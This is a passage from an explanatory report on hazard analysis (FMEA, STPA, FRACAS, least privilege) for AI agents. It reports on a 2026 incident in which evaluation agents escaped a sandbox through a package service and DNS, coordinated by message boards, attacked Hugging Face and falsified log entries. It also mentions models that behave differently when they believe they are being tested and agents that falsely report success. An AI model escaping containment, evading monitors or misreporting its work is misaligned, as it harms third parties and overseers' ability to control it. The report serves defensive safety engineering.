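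This result is weak evidence against analysis before deployment. Wu tested rules that came from earlier failures, not an FMEA or any other systematic search. The collection also leaves out any incident that the checks stopped, which biases the result towards zero. The study covers only one system, and Wu classified its incidents with the help of the AI model Claude, without independent reviewers.

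### Which of the 22 could an FMEA have listed?

Several of the failures are standard ways for a function to fail. "Run every registered job on schedule" can fail because the job never starts, and a team filling in the detection score would notice that a job that never starts leaves no log. "Copy the data to the external disk" can fail the same way. The team would probably not have guessed that the operating system would block the backup, but an alarm that goes off when there is no fresh backup works whatever the cause. The function "Warn the owner when the message gateway is down" failed during a nine-hour outage, partly because a filter for quiet hours also held back the emergency alerts.

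The invented crisis is harder to anticipate before deployment. A team might have listed "passes an error message on as data" as a failure, but it would probably have expected the effect to be garbled text and rated the severity low.

In another incident, the model saved a note that its task was complete, using a filename that had a special meaning for the runtime. The runtime then instructed the model to answer with a short code and deleted that code from every outgoing message, so the owner got no replies for 13 hours. Because each component worked as designed, FMEA is less likely to find this problem than STPA or an inspection of which files the model may write to.

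The least likely candidate is an evening digest that announced a software release that had not happened. The model had read a list of relevant research papers and inferred that the owner's project must have been published. The papers were real, and the runtime function that failed is hard to name.

These judgements come from someone who already knows which incidents occurred. A fair test, which Wu did not run, would give a team the runtime's design from March, without the incidents, and compare the team's hazard table with what happened next. The count should include listed hazards that never occurred, because a team could anticipate almost anything by writing a long enough table.

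### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) reviews a much larger failure, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. According to the report, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, without internet access, but they could use an internal service that supplied software packages. They left messages for each other on this service and exploited previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

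METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

After an outage on 4 July, responders at OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the package service. They revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weak points they had found and brought a rebuilt service online. The tests resumed on 7 July, and on 8 July agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board. The repair had closed particular routes, but the agents still shared a service connected to the internet. The leaders in charge of the response had not understood how much the agents were communicating,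 so they had little reason to change this arrangement.

An internal team had already seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, responders traced it to the test, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI accepts that "with the benefit of hindsight" some of them should have led to an earlier response.

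These signs are better evidence than a judgement made afterwards because people recorded them at the time, but hindsight still affects how they look. OpenAI does not report how many other alerts its staff correctly dismissed in the same weeks, and strange network traffic is normal in a test of hacking skills. The outcome was not obvious to specialists either, and one of the investigators wrote an essay about it titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

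A review's findings also depend on how far back it goes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's discovery that its own models were responsible. OpenAI's later report traces the first message to 12 May, ten weeks before that discovery. A review that went back only to July would have missed the training runs in which OpenAI believes the models learned to communicate this way.

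Two reviews can emphasise different causes even when the outcome is known. OpenAI describes the search for solutions online as a primary driver. METR concluded that the agents were mostly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked, because many already had an answer but expected the scorer to reject it. The difference affects the choice of fix, since hiding the answers better would do little about agents that already have them.

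METR's evidence had gaps as well. Most of the agents' records lacked some activity, and in about 7% the agents had falsified a few entries as small experiments. There was so much material that METR left much of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text, although METR states that the text notes every removal important to the conclusions. A review depends on records that the failing system produced, which is another reason to store the maintenance agent's log where the agent cannot alter it.

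### The assumptions that failed

OpenAI's account implies at least four assumptions in the design of the tests that turned out to be wrong. For each of them, one can now write a convincing failure mode:

| Assumption | What happened | Failure mode, written afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The package service only supplies packages | It became the agents' main route to the internet | Service forwards a request to another destination |
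| Agents that run separately stay separate | They left messages for each other in the shared service | Service stores text that other agents can read |
| Agents stop when they cannot solve a task | No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among these | Runtime gives the agent no safe way to report an impossible task |
| Isolation is enough while other safeguards are off | Agents escaped, and the monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on these tests | Sandbox fails and nothing else raises an alarm in time |

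The right-hand column is not proof that an FMEA would have caught the problem, because its rows fit only as a result of being drawn from the middle column. A team working in April would have had to find them among many other possibilities and then convince somebody to act. OpenAI had tested the sandbox and believed it was secure, so a team could well have written down the first failure mode, given it an occurrence score of 1 and moved on.

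The same caution applies to controls. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI also used the investigation's findings to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. If the current system includes those improvements, the incident is no longer an independent test of it.

In response, OpenAI is isolating risky workloads behind several independent barriers, so that one compromised service does not give access to the internet. It now requires monitoring of the models' reasoning whenever models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in evaluations or reinforcement learning. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve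 its restart, and is training models to stop safely when a task is impossible. These changes go well beyond the early July repair and show how much more a company can be persuaded to do after a serious incident.

In a test that OpenAI built after the incident, running the models in the ChatGPT production harness with its standing instructions could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. In its technical report, OpenAI describes similar experiments with the Codex harness as preliminary.

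Other companies can use an incident review in their own analysis before deployment. In SC Media, Ziv Karliner, chief executive of the security vendor Pillar Security, recommends testing what an agent does when its task is blocked or a tool fails. His company has an interest in such advice, but the test takes little effort. The software company can assign the maintenance agent a ticket that it can't complete with its tools, and check whether it hands the ticket back or looks for another way into the database.

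### FRACAS: returning failures to the analysis

Reliability engineers have long had a procedure for connecting reviews to design, called FRACAS (failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system). The US military set out requirements for it in *MIL-HDBK-2155, Military Handbook* (1995), which replaced an earlier standard. In 2019, the US military confirmed that the handbook was still valid in a notice titled *Failure Reporting, Analysis and Corrective Action Taken*. The handbook's steps are to report a failure, analyse it, verify it, correct it and close the report. The handbook also provides for a Failure Review Board.

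Suppose a customer asks to have her address corrected. An engineer approves the correction, but the record then changes, so the tool server correctly refuses the write. The model still posts the comment "Your address has been updated". A week later, the customer complains that an invoice went to her old address.

A support employee reports the failure with the ticket number, the log, and the versions of the model and runtime. The team repeats the refused write on a test database, and the model posts a false comment in 3 of 20 runs. In Wu's terms, the refusal is the trigger. The amplifier is that the runtime publishes whatever comment the model writes, and the concealer is that nobody compares the comments with the record of writes. The team corrects the amplifier by having the runtime write the sentence about the outcome from the tool server's record and keep the ticket open after a refused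 write. Someone who did not work on the repair closes the report once the test passes with the repair switched on and fails with it switched off.

*What Information Should a FRACAS Capture?*, in the manual of the software vendor PTC, includes the failure mode, its severity and the verified corrective action in the record. These match the columns of an FMEA, so the team can transfer them easily. PTC's *What is the FRACAS Process?* recommends applying the findings to future designs. The team should update the FMEA before it closes the report rather than wait for the next design.

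In this case the table already has a suitable row, "marks a ticket as finished based only on the model's report". The team adds the refused write as a cause and bases the occurrence score on the complaints and logs instead of a guess. It also looks for the same mechanism elsewhere and finds that the model could record a refused change in its memory file as a success. If the table had no such row, the team would also have to work out why its search had missed the failure and repeat that part of the search for the other functions.

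### FMEA scores for sorting failures in operation

Once an agent handles hundreds of tickets a week, its monitors may report more problems than anyone can investigate. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, adapt FMEA to decide which problems a person should see. They describe the adapted method as triage during operation "rather than a design-time risk identification tool".

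Their test system was an agent for checking financial documents in an audit. They ran it 220 times, on 120 sets of invented documents and on versions of 100 of those sets that each had one planted error. The monitors produced 10,453 findings, each rated on a four-level severity scale adapted from a US military safety standard. No finding received the highest rating. The rules sent the 243 rated "critical" to a person and the 10,210 rated "marginal" to automatic tracking.

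This cut the number of findings for human review by a factor of 43, to 243. Of those, 220 were not real problems but came from a flaw in the test set-up, which counted hidden files as missing documents. The method is meant to consider probability and exposure as well as severity, but the experiment used severity alone. Boston and colleagues report no data from a system in real use.

The experiment also shows why scores for triage can't replace scores for design. The agent had a known defect that made it read every document as if it were an invoice, which caused nearly all of the marginal findings, about 46 per run. Each finding was a single badly read document, so the low rating was reasonable, and the triage rules sent the defect's 10,057 findings to automatic tracking. But the defect also helped hide every planted error, since the monitors' findings looked the same with and without the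 errors. In an FMEA, "applies the invoice template to every document" would be a single row with a high severity, and the team would repair it before release.

The scales have similar names in both uses, but they measure different things:

| Score | In design | In triage |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | The worst effect the failure mode could have | The effect of this particular finding |
| Occurrence or probability | How often the team expects the failure | How often it has happened and may recur |
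| Detection or exposure | Whether anyone would notice before the damage is permanent | How far the effects have already spread |
| Decision | Whether to change the runtime or block its release | Who investigates, and how soon |

The software company can use severity to decide which reports the on-call engineer reads first. It should also group identical findings and send each group to a developer as one possible defect, however minor the individual findings appear. A refused write on one ticket may need no attention, but if every ticket since Tuesday has had one, somebody has probably changed the database, and the team should reopen the corresponding row of the FMEA.

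## How well does the method work for AI agents, and what are its limits?

Hazard analysis takes time that the software company could use for more tests or a second engineer on call, so it matters whether it prevents losses. There is little evidence on this for AI agents. Researchers have applied STPA to a calendar agent and a coding agent, and others have adapted FMEA to agents in general. These projects show that the methods produce findings, but none compared a team that used a method with a similar team that didn't, or counted later losses. The best evidence about results comes from Google and concerns conventional software.

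### Google's experience with STPA

In 2021, Tim Falzone of Google and John Thomas, who co-wrote the STPA handbook, described a pilot at the company in *STPA at Google*. Two engineers spent five months part-time using STPA to look for threats to a service's reliability. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) quotes their conclusion that doing the analysis up front "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents".

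If part-time means half-time, that is a good result for about five months of one person's work. But the people who made the claim already knew which incidents had occurred. The claim also holds only if someone would have acted on the findings in time, and it doesn't show what the same two engineers would have found in five months by another method, such as reading old incident reports.

*The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, USENIX, 2024) uses a 2021 outage to explain what kind of problem the method finds. A program at Google reduces the computing quota of any service that consistently uses less than its share. It received a wrong figure for a critical service's usage and calculated a quota far below what the service needed. The system delayed the reduction for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it sent no notice that a reduction was pending. When the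 new quota took effect, it caused a significant outage.

The maintenance agent's first design had a similar flaw, because an approved command could wait in a queue without the engineer hearing any more about it. Google's engineers had worked hard on calculating quotas but understood less well where the usage figures came from. Falzone and Treynor Sloss report the same imbalance in many of the systems they have analysed. This is a reason to examine the results that a runtime's tools return as closely as the commands they receive.

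They also report that an analysis takes engineer-weeks and that the work has uncovered hundreds of scenarios, which teams dealt with through quick fixes or planned engineering. They don't say how many of these scenarios would have led to an outage, and once a team has fixed one, nobody can find out whether it would have. In a conference talk, *STPA for Software Systems*, Klein, Holthaus and Barroso (2025) say that Barroso has spent five years applying STPA and a related method for investigating accidents to dozens of Google's internal systems. Google presumably finds the work worthwhile, although a measured fall in outages would be better evidence that it is.

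Google's experience with STPA is a reasonable guide to the maintenance agent's tool server, approval queue and log. These are ordinary software like the quota program, which did exactly what its developers had designed it to do with the figure it received. That experience is a poor guide to whether STPA would anticipate what a language model proposes.

Mylius recommends that AI companies run their own trial. One or two people would take a single threat, interview the staff who know the system, and compare their results with the risks the company had already identified. The company would record the hours spent and the severity of any new risks. The trial would show whether STPA finds risks that current practice misses, but not whether finding them prevents losses.

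It would also avoid a problem with outside studies, which is that an analyst working from public documents can't tell a missing control from an unpublished one. Carlucci and colleagues built their generic coding agent from such documents. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reports that the public record names nobody with the power to pause or restrict a model, but adds that someone inside a given company may have that job.

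### Failures that nobody listed

A team cannot list every failure in advance, which is the most obvious objection to hazard analysis. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a way to look for failures the team missed. Researchers set up agents in an isolated server environment and gave them email accounts, a private Discord server, persistent storage, and tools with access to the operating system. Each agent ran continuously on its own virtual machine and had an owner, but other people could also message it. The researchers then acted as a red team, looking for ways to make the agents misbehave.

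This kind of test suits what *Agents of Chaos* calls "unknown unknowns", because a single concrete example is often enough to prove that a weakness exists. Testers don't have to predict the failure, define it or estimate its frequency first. But the test doesn't measure how often failures occur, and finding none in a week proves little.

The set-up is worth copying for the maintenance agent, because most of the company's release tests give the agent one ticket and then reset it. A customer who files five tickets in a week, each of which leaves a harmless-looking note in memory, might cause a failure that no single ticket would. Before release, the company could have a few employees play such customers on a test system that keeps the memory file from day to day.

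Testing still leaves some failures undiscovered. The best answer to this is to limit permissions, which works even against causes that nobody listed. If the tool server's database account cannot delete customers, a deletion command will fail whether it comes from a misread ticket, a planted note or a fault in the runtime's own code. In a companion report on the risks of agents, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) makes least privilege, the rule that an agent should have only the permissions it needs, the first of ten principles. The principles follow the stages of development, so the first isn't necessarily the most important.

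With least privilege, the team no longer needs to list every cause of a wrong deletion. It still needs to list the losses to protect against, but that list is much shorter. STPA is better suited to this than FMEA because it starts with losses, while an FMEA team that forgets a function may never consider the losses that function could cause.

Even a short list of losses can leave out a serious one. The software company's three losses all concern the company and its customers, but the first design gave the container open network access, so the agent could also harm outsiders. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents harmed a company that had no part in the test. The software company should add "the agent damages someone else's systems" to its losses, which would give it a strong reason to restrict the container to permitted addresses.

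Permissions also can't prevent an agent from doing harm with an action it is allowed to take. An agent with permission to correct contact details can redirect a customer's invoices to a stranger. The company can only reduce this risk, for example by sending a confirmation to the old address before the change takes effect.

### Agents that look for a way round

Crooked Timber's *If a chatbot prompt like 'find Australian medicine statistics' results in a website breach* (2026), an opinion piece, goes further and calls the idea of constraining agents with guardrails or harnesses "naive in the extreme". It argues that people give a program a task so that it will get around whatever stands in the way, and that an agent whose inner workings nobody understands will treat an outside constraint as one more obstacle.

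If that is right, past failure rates are a poor basis for scores. Suppose the maintenance agent has completed 1,000 tickets without searching the code repository for a database password. If those tickets were a fair sample of future ones, the company could be fairly confident that such searches occur in fewer than 0.3% of runs. But the agent had the "run query" tool in all 1,000 runs and no reason to search. Replacing that tool with three narrow ones changes the agent's behaviour. Some tickets become impossible to finish, and the earlier runs don't show what the agent will do with them.

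Long (2026), a doctoral student among safety researchers at the University of York, raises a related doubt about safety engineering as a whole. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, he argues that it isn't clear how to apply these methods to advanced AI systems, or whether they work. He says anyone who tries soon runs into the unsolved scientific questions of agent foundations, a field that studies the theory of intelligent agents.

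To argue that a system is safe, engineers normally draw a boundary around it and state the environmental conditions under which the argument holds. They usually consider harm from intended use rather than from attacks. They overlook risks they are responsible for if the boundary is too small, and have to address risks they cannot control if it is too large.

A maintenance agent that was capable enough would make this analysis harder. It installs packages and writes notes for later runs, so it changes the conditions the company specified. If it found a password in the repository, it could act on systems outside the boundary. If the tool server rejected a write and the agent looked for another way to make it, the agent would be carrying out its assigned task and attacking the server at the same time, which blurs the distinction between intended use and attack.

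The objection has less force against claims that don't depend on predicting the model. The tool server refuses repeated writes whether the model sends them by mistake or deliberately, provided that the model can't alter the server or reach the database by another route. For such controls, Long's problem is limited to whether the model can alter or bypass them.

Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, collects incidents that show the danger of relying on a single barrier. Green is a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University who says he is mostly refereeing other people's arguments about AI safety. In the Hugging Face incident, unknown flaws in a single package service were enough to let OpenAI's agents out. When OpenAI rebuilt the service's machine, it left an operating system flaw unpatched, although details of the flaw had been public for weeks. In September,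 OpenAI caught another agent using DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, to contact an outside chatbot.

Some of these failures count more against hazard analysis than others. No team could have listed the unknown flaws individually, although it could have assumed that the package service might have some. But a competent review of every route out of the sandbox should have included the unpatched flaw and the DNS route, because checking for known flaws is routine and security specialists have long known that programs can smuggle data out through DNS. Those two failures suggest that companies need to do hazard analysis more thoroughly.

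The incidents also involved OpenAI's training and evaluation systems, including tests of hacking skill. An agent that corrects addresses has less reason to attack its own runtime, but the company shouldn't rely on this, because the agent may have a reason to do so when it can't finish a ticket.

### Design strategies that need no probabilities

If a team can't list every event or estimate its frequency, it can still limit the damage. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, start from the usual definition of risk:

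R = Σ fᵢcᵢ

For each possible event *i*, the analyst multiplies its frequency per year, *f*, by its consequence, *c*, and then adds up the results. This requires a complete list of events and a frequency for each. Gutfraind and Bier argue that language-model systems rarely offer either, particularly when an adversary adapts to the defences. They point instead to a catalogue of more than 100 strategies that other fields use without needing probabilities. Five of them could apply to the maintenance agent as follows:

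| Strategy | General idea | Possible use for the maintenance agent |
|---|---|---|
| Safety margin | Build in more capacity than the expected load requires | The company can restore deactivated accounts for 30 days, although most customers would complain within a week |
| Firebreak | Put a gap between users and sensitive data | A run can reach only the records of customers named in its ticket |
| Fail-safe default | Enter a safe state when something unexpected happens | If the log stops accepting entries, the tool server refuses all writes |
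| Layers of different kinds | Use several unlike barriers | Outgoing traffic must pass a list of permitted addresses and a separate limit on volume |
| Honeypot | Set out a decoy that reveals an intruder | A false database password in the repository opens nothing, but alerts the engineer if anyone tries it |

A firebreak, such as a cap on how many customers' records each run can change, limits the damage from a fault even when nobody knows how often the fault will occur. Suppose the cap is 10 customers, the agent handles 20 tickets a day, one per run, and an engineer compares the changes with the tickets every evening. A fault can then damage the records of at most 200 customers before someone has a chance to notice, even if it affects every run and nobody had thought of its cause. Tickets that require changes to the records of more than 10 customers would need separate approval.

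The bound covers only wrong data. A command that locked the accounts table would affect every customer at once, so the company also needs a time limit on database commands. The calculation also assumes that the firebreak holds. Evidence from OpenAI shows that barriers sometimes fail, so the company should enforce the firebreak in both the database account's permissions and the tool server, and look for faults that would defeat both.

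The honeypot is particularly useful against an agent that looks for a way around its restrictions. It reveals the search before the agent finds a real password, even if the team doesn't know what triggered it. A capable model might recognise the decoy and avoid it, so an untouched honeypot doesn't prove that the agent never searched.

These strategies have had little testing on AI systems. Gutfraind and Bier cite one earlier study, which reviewed the catalogue for a system that answers questions from a knowledge base. The review rated 15% of the strategies as highly promising and new to the project, which had already considered or used another 31%. These figures are judgements about ideas, not measured reductions in errors, and the study did not look at attacks. Gutfraind and Bier acknowledge that once a company has enough data, estimating frequencies may lead to cheaper protection.

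Their catalogue also includes HAZOP, fault trees and a version of FMEA. Systems with compartments and fail-safe defaults still need hazard analysis, because someone has to work out where the compartments should go and which state is safe. Even refusing a write can be unsafe, as the blocked correction showed.

### Agents with no fixed function

An FMEA starts from a system's function, but a general-purpose agent has no fixed function. "Do whatever the user asks" gives the analyst no standard for identifying a failure. Doshi and colleagues therefore limited their proposal to agents for specific tasks. The opinion piece on Crooked Timber goes further, arguing that in most cases the only solution is to give up many of the abilities that make agents useful, such as logging in to websites with passwords and making payments for the user.

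Whether a company has to give up so much usefulness for safety depends on who controls the system its agent acts on. The software company owns its database, so it could switch to three narrow tools and give up only some of the tickets. A personal assistant that books flights can't be limited this way unless the airline provides a narrow tool. If the assistant logs in as the user, it can also cancel her other bookings and spend her points. The tradeoff between safety and usefulness in that case is much closer to the one the opinion piece describes.

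Another reply is that a runtime can have fixed functions even if its agent doesn't. "Run a command without letting it reach any address outside the permitted list" is the same requirement whether the command builds a website or analyses sales figures. A team can therefore carry out an FMEA on the container, approval step and stopping rule of a general-purpose agent, but not on limits that depend on what the task means. For example, no fixed rule can determine which of a user's documents are relevant to an email she has asked the agent to write.

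The company could also split the maintenance agent into three, one each for code, contact details and retention periods. Each would be easier to analyse and have fewer permissions. But if the agents hand tickets to one another, the company also has to analyse those handovers, where information can be lost. A small company is probably better off with one agent and three narrow tools.

The piece also proposes shifting the cost of damage caused by an agent to the person who writes the prompt, the company that produces the agent, or both. The first question would then be "what could go wrong if we let it run", which hazard analysis is meant to answer. A developer that must pay for a wrong deletion has more reason to give up a convenient permission than one whose customers bear the loss.

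### Language models as analysts

A language model can draft in minutes a hazard analysis that would take a team weeks. Mylius argues that a systematic method makes using a model this way more practical, because it breaks the analysis into small steps and leaves a record that people can check.

Tetteh and colleagues built their STPA tool in this way. The tool creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action, and the model must either describe a hazard or justify why none applies. The model therefore can't skip a combination by accident. But it writes the control structure freely. If it left the import job out of the maintenance agent's control structure, the tool would create no slots for that job, and the late deletion could go unnoticed in a table that looked complete.

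They then had the tool analyse its own design, to see whether it would find the safety principles they had written for it. A pair of strong models recovered 18 of 21 principles for the content of an analysis and all 8 for the supporting software, such as keeping a log of every call to the model. A weaker pair recovered 12 of 21 and 3 of 8. A company that uses a cheap model could therefore get a much less complete analysis.

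These figures measure agreement with a list that the tool's developers wrote, not with failures that occurred. A program searched the model's output for certain wording to decide whether it had recovered a principle, so an analysis could score a point by mentioning a topic without saying anything useful about it. When a language model judged the same outputs as a cross-check, it agreed only modestly with the program (kappa = 0.39). Tetteh and colleagues also report that an early result, in which stronger instructions seemed to produce full coverage, disappeared when they repeated the test under fixed conditions.

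Instructions did improve the average safety score on 20 adversarial test prompts, which rose from 1.03 to 1.85 when the model had the specific principles. General advice to be helpful, harmless and honest made no difference. The tool's developers also list the mistakes they expect from a model without such guidance, including references to safety standards that don't exist and constraints too vague to test. An engineer can catch many of these by asking for a test for each constraint.

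A second model's analysis can serve as a check on the first, but the two are hard to compare. The tool first compared two analyses by their labels and reported complete disagreement, because the models had given the same controllers different names. Matching by shared words worked better but still missed many equivalent entries, so a team needs to compare what the rows mean, which takes time.

*From "ChatGPT, list hazards" to reliable hazard identification*, an abstract from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, compares experts using an AI assistant with an off-the-shelf model and with experts working without it. The assistant expands a short description, an engineer reviews the fuller version, and the assistant then proposes hazards using stored safety knowledge. In a limited manufacturing case, this method identified hazards better than the off-the-shelf model and took experts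 less effort than traditional workshops, but its results were less complete than those of experts working without the assistant.

That shortfall matters because an engineer reviewing a draft can delete a silly row in seconds but may not notice that one is missing. The software company should therefore have its staff write their own list first, then ask the model for additions. Gutfraind and Bier, who use a model to match strategies to projects, likewise find most of the raw output infeasible or too complex but some suggestions interesting. The company should also use a different model from the one that runs the maintenance agent, so that the two are less likely to overlook the same hazards.

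### Labour and expertise

Sources disagree about whether STPA takes a lot of work, and the few available figures vary widely. *STPA for program management* (2025), a set of slides about a programme that selects training material on generative AI, reports about 50 hours in total, with two facilitators and the programme's owner meeting for roughly an hour a week over four months. If Google's pilot was half-time work, it took about 800 hours, or 16 times as many. The training programme had only a few controllers and no software to inspect, so analysing a runtime with access to a production database would probably take at least 50 hours.

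Mylius responds to the objection that STPA costs too much by arguing that a team can start with the losses it fears most, reuse much of the control structure for later versions, and save money by correcting defects early. He thinks that someone who already works in system safety can learn the method in a few weeks. The software company has nobody like that, so it would have to pay for training or outside help. Google can spread such costs over many systems. It teaches the method to its own engineers, and its *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* reports increasing success in using STPA to find problems before they cause an outage.

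Google has also changed the method. In its podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, Google engineers discuss adapting "pure" STPA to make it more practical for commercial software. This is sensible, but a small company that shortens the method in its own way can't assume it will get Google's results or those in the handbook.

Updating a runtime's hazard analysis may take more work than the first analysis. The company has to revisit part of it for each new model, tool or permission, and a supplier may change its model several times a year. The company can limit this work by spending most of its time on the few functions that can cause permanent loss. Fifty hours on production writes would probably do more good than five hours on each of ten functions, most of which have effects the company can undo.

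### False confidence and analysis for the record

A long table can make a runtime look safer than it is, because STPA covers only the functions and commands that the team wrote down, and readers can't see which ones the team forgot. Mylius rightly argues that without a systematic method, nobody can have high confidence that an analysis has found every significant risk, but using such a method doesn't guarantee that confidence. Mylius also accepts that STPA depends on expert judgement, but replies that numerical estimates would be no better where data is scarce and the worst events have never happened.

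Incentives can also bias the analysis. If the company asks its lead developer to show that the agent is safe, she will tend to look for evidence that it is, and even if she is honest, she may stop searching as soon as the safety case seems convincing. It would help to pay someone else to argue that the agent is unsafe and to give the head of operations both documents.

Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI governance* describes companies that list their models, assess the risks and file the committee's decision, then treat the paperwork as if it controlled the risk. They approve a system at one point in time, but its behaviour keeps changing with its memory, the documents it retrieves and the state left by earlier actions. A list of approved models can be accurate and still not show that an agent has gained a new tool.

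The article adds that an agent may undermine the review, for instance by falsely reporting success. In simulations by Anthropic, models behaved less harmfully when they described the scenario as an evaluation than when they took it to be real. The article cautions that these results aren't evidence of how models routinely behave. They still give the company a reason to make some test tickets indistinguishable from real ones, and to prefer evidence that doesn't depend on the model's conduct, such as a tool server refusing a scripted deletion.

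Mylius advises keeping the analysis focused on action, drawing on the Nimrod Review, an inquiry into the loss of a British military aircraft in Afghanistan. The head of operations can check this without expertise in FMEA or STPA. She can ask which parts of the design changed because of the analysis, choose a few rows of the table at random, and have a developer demonstrate the test for each one with the control switched off and then on. She should also check whether the agent's tools have changed since the table was last updated. If they have, she should refuse to sign until the team has gone through the affected rows again.
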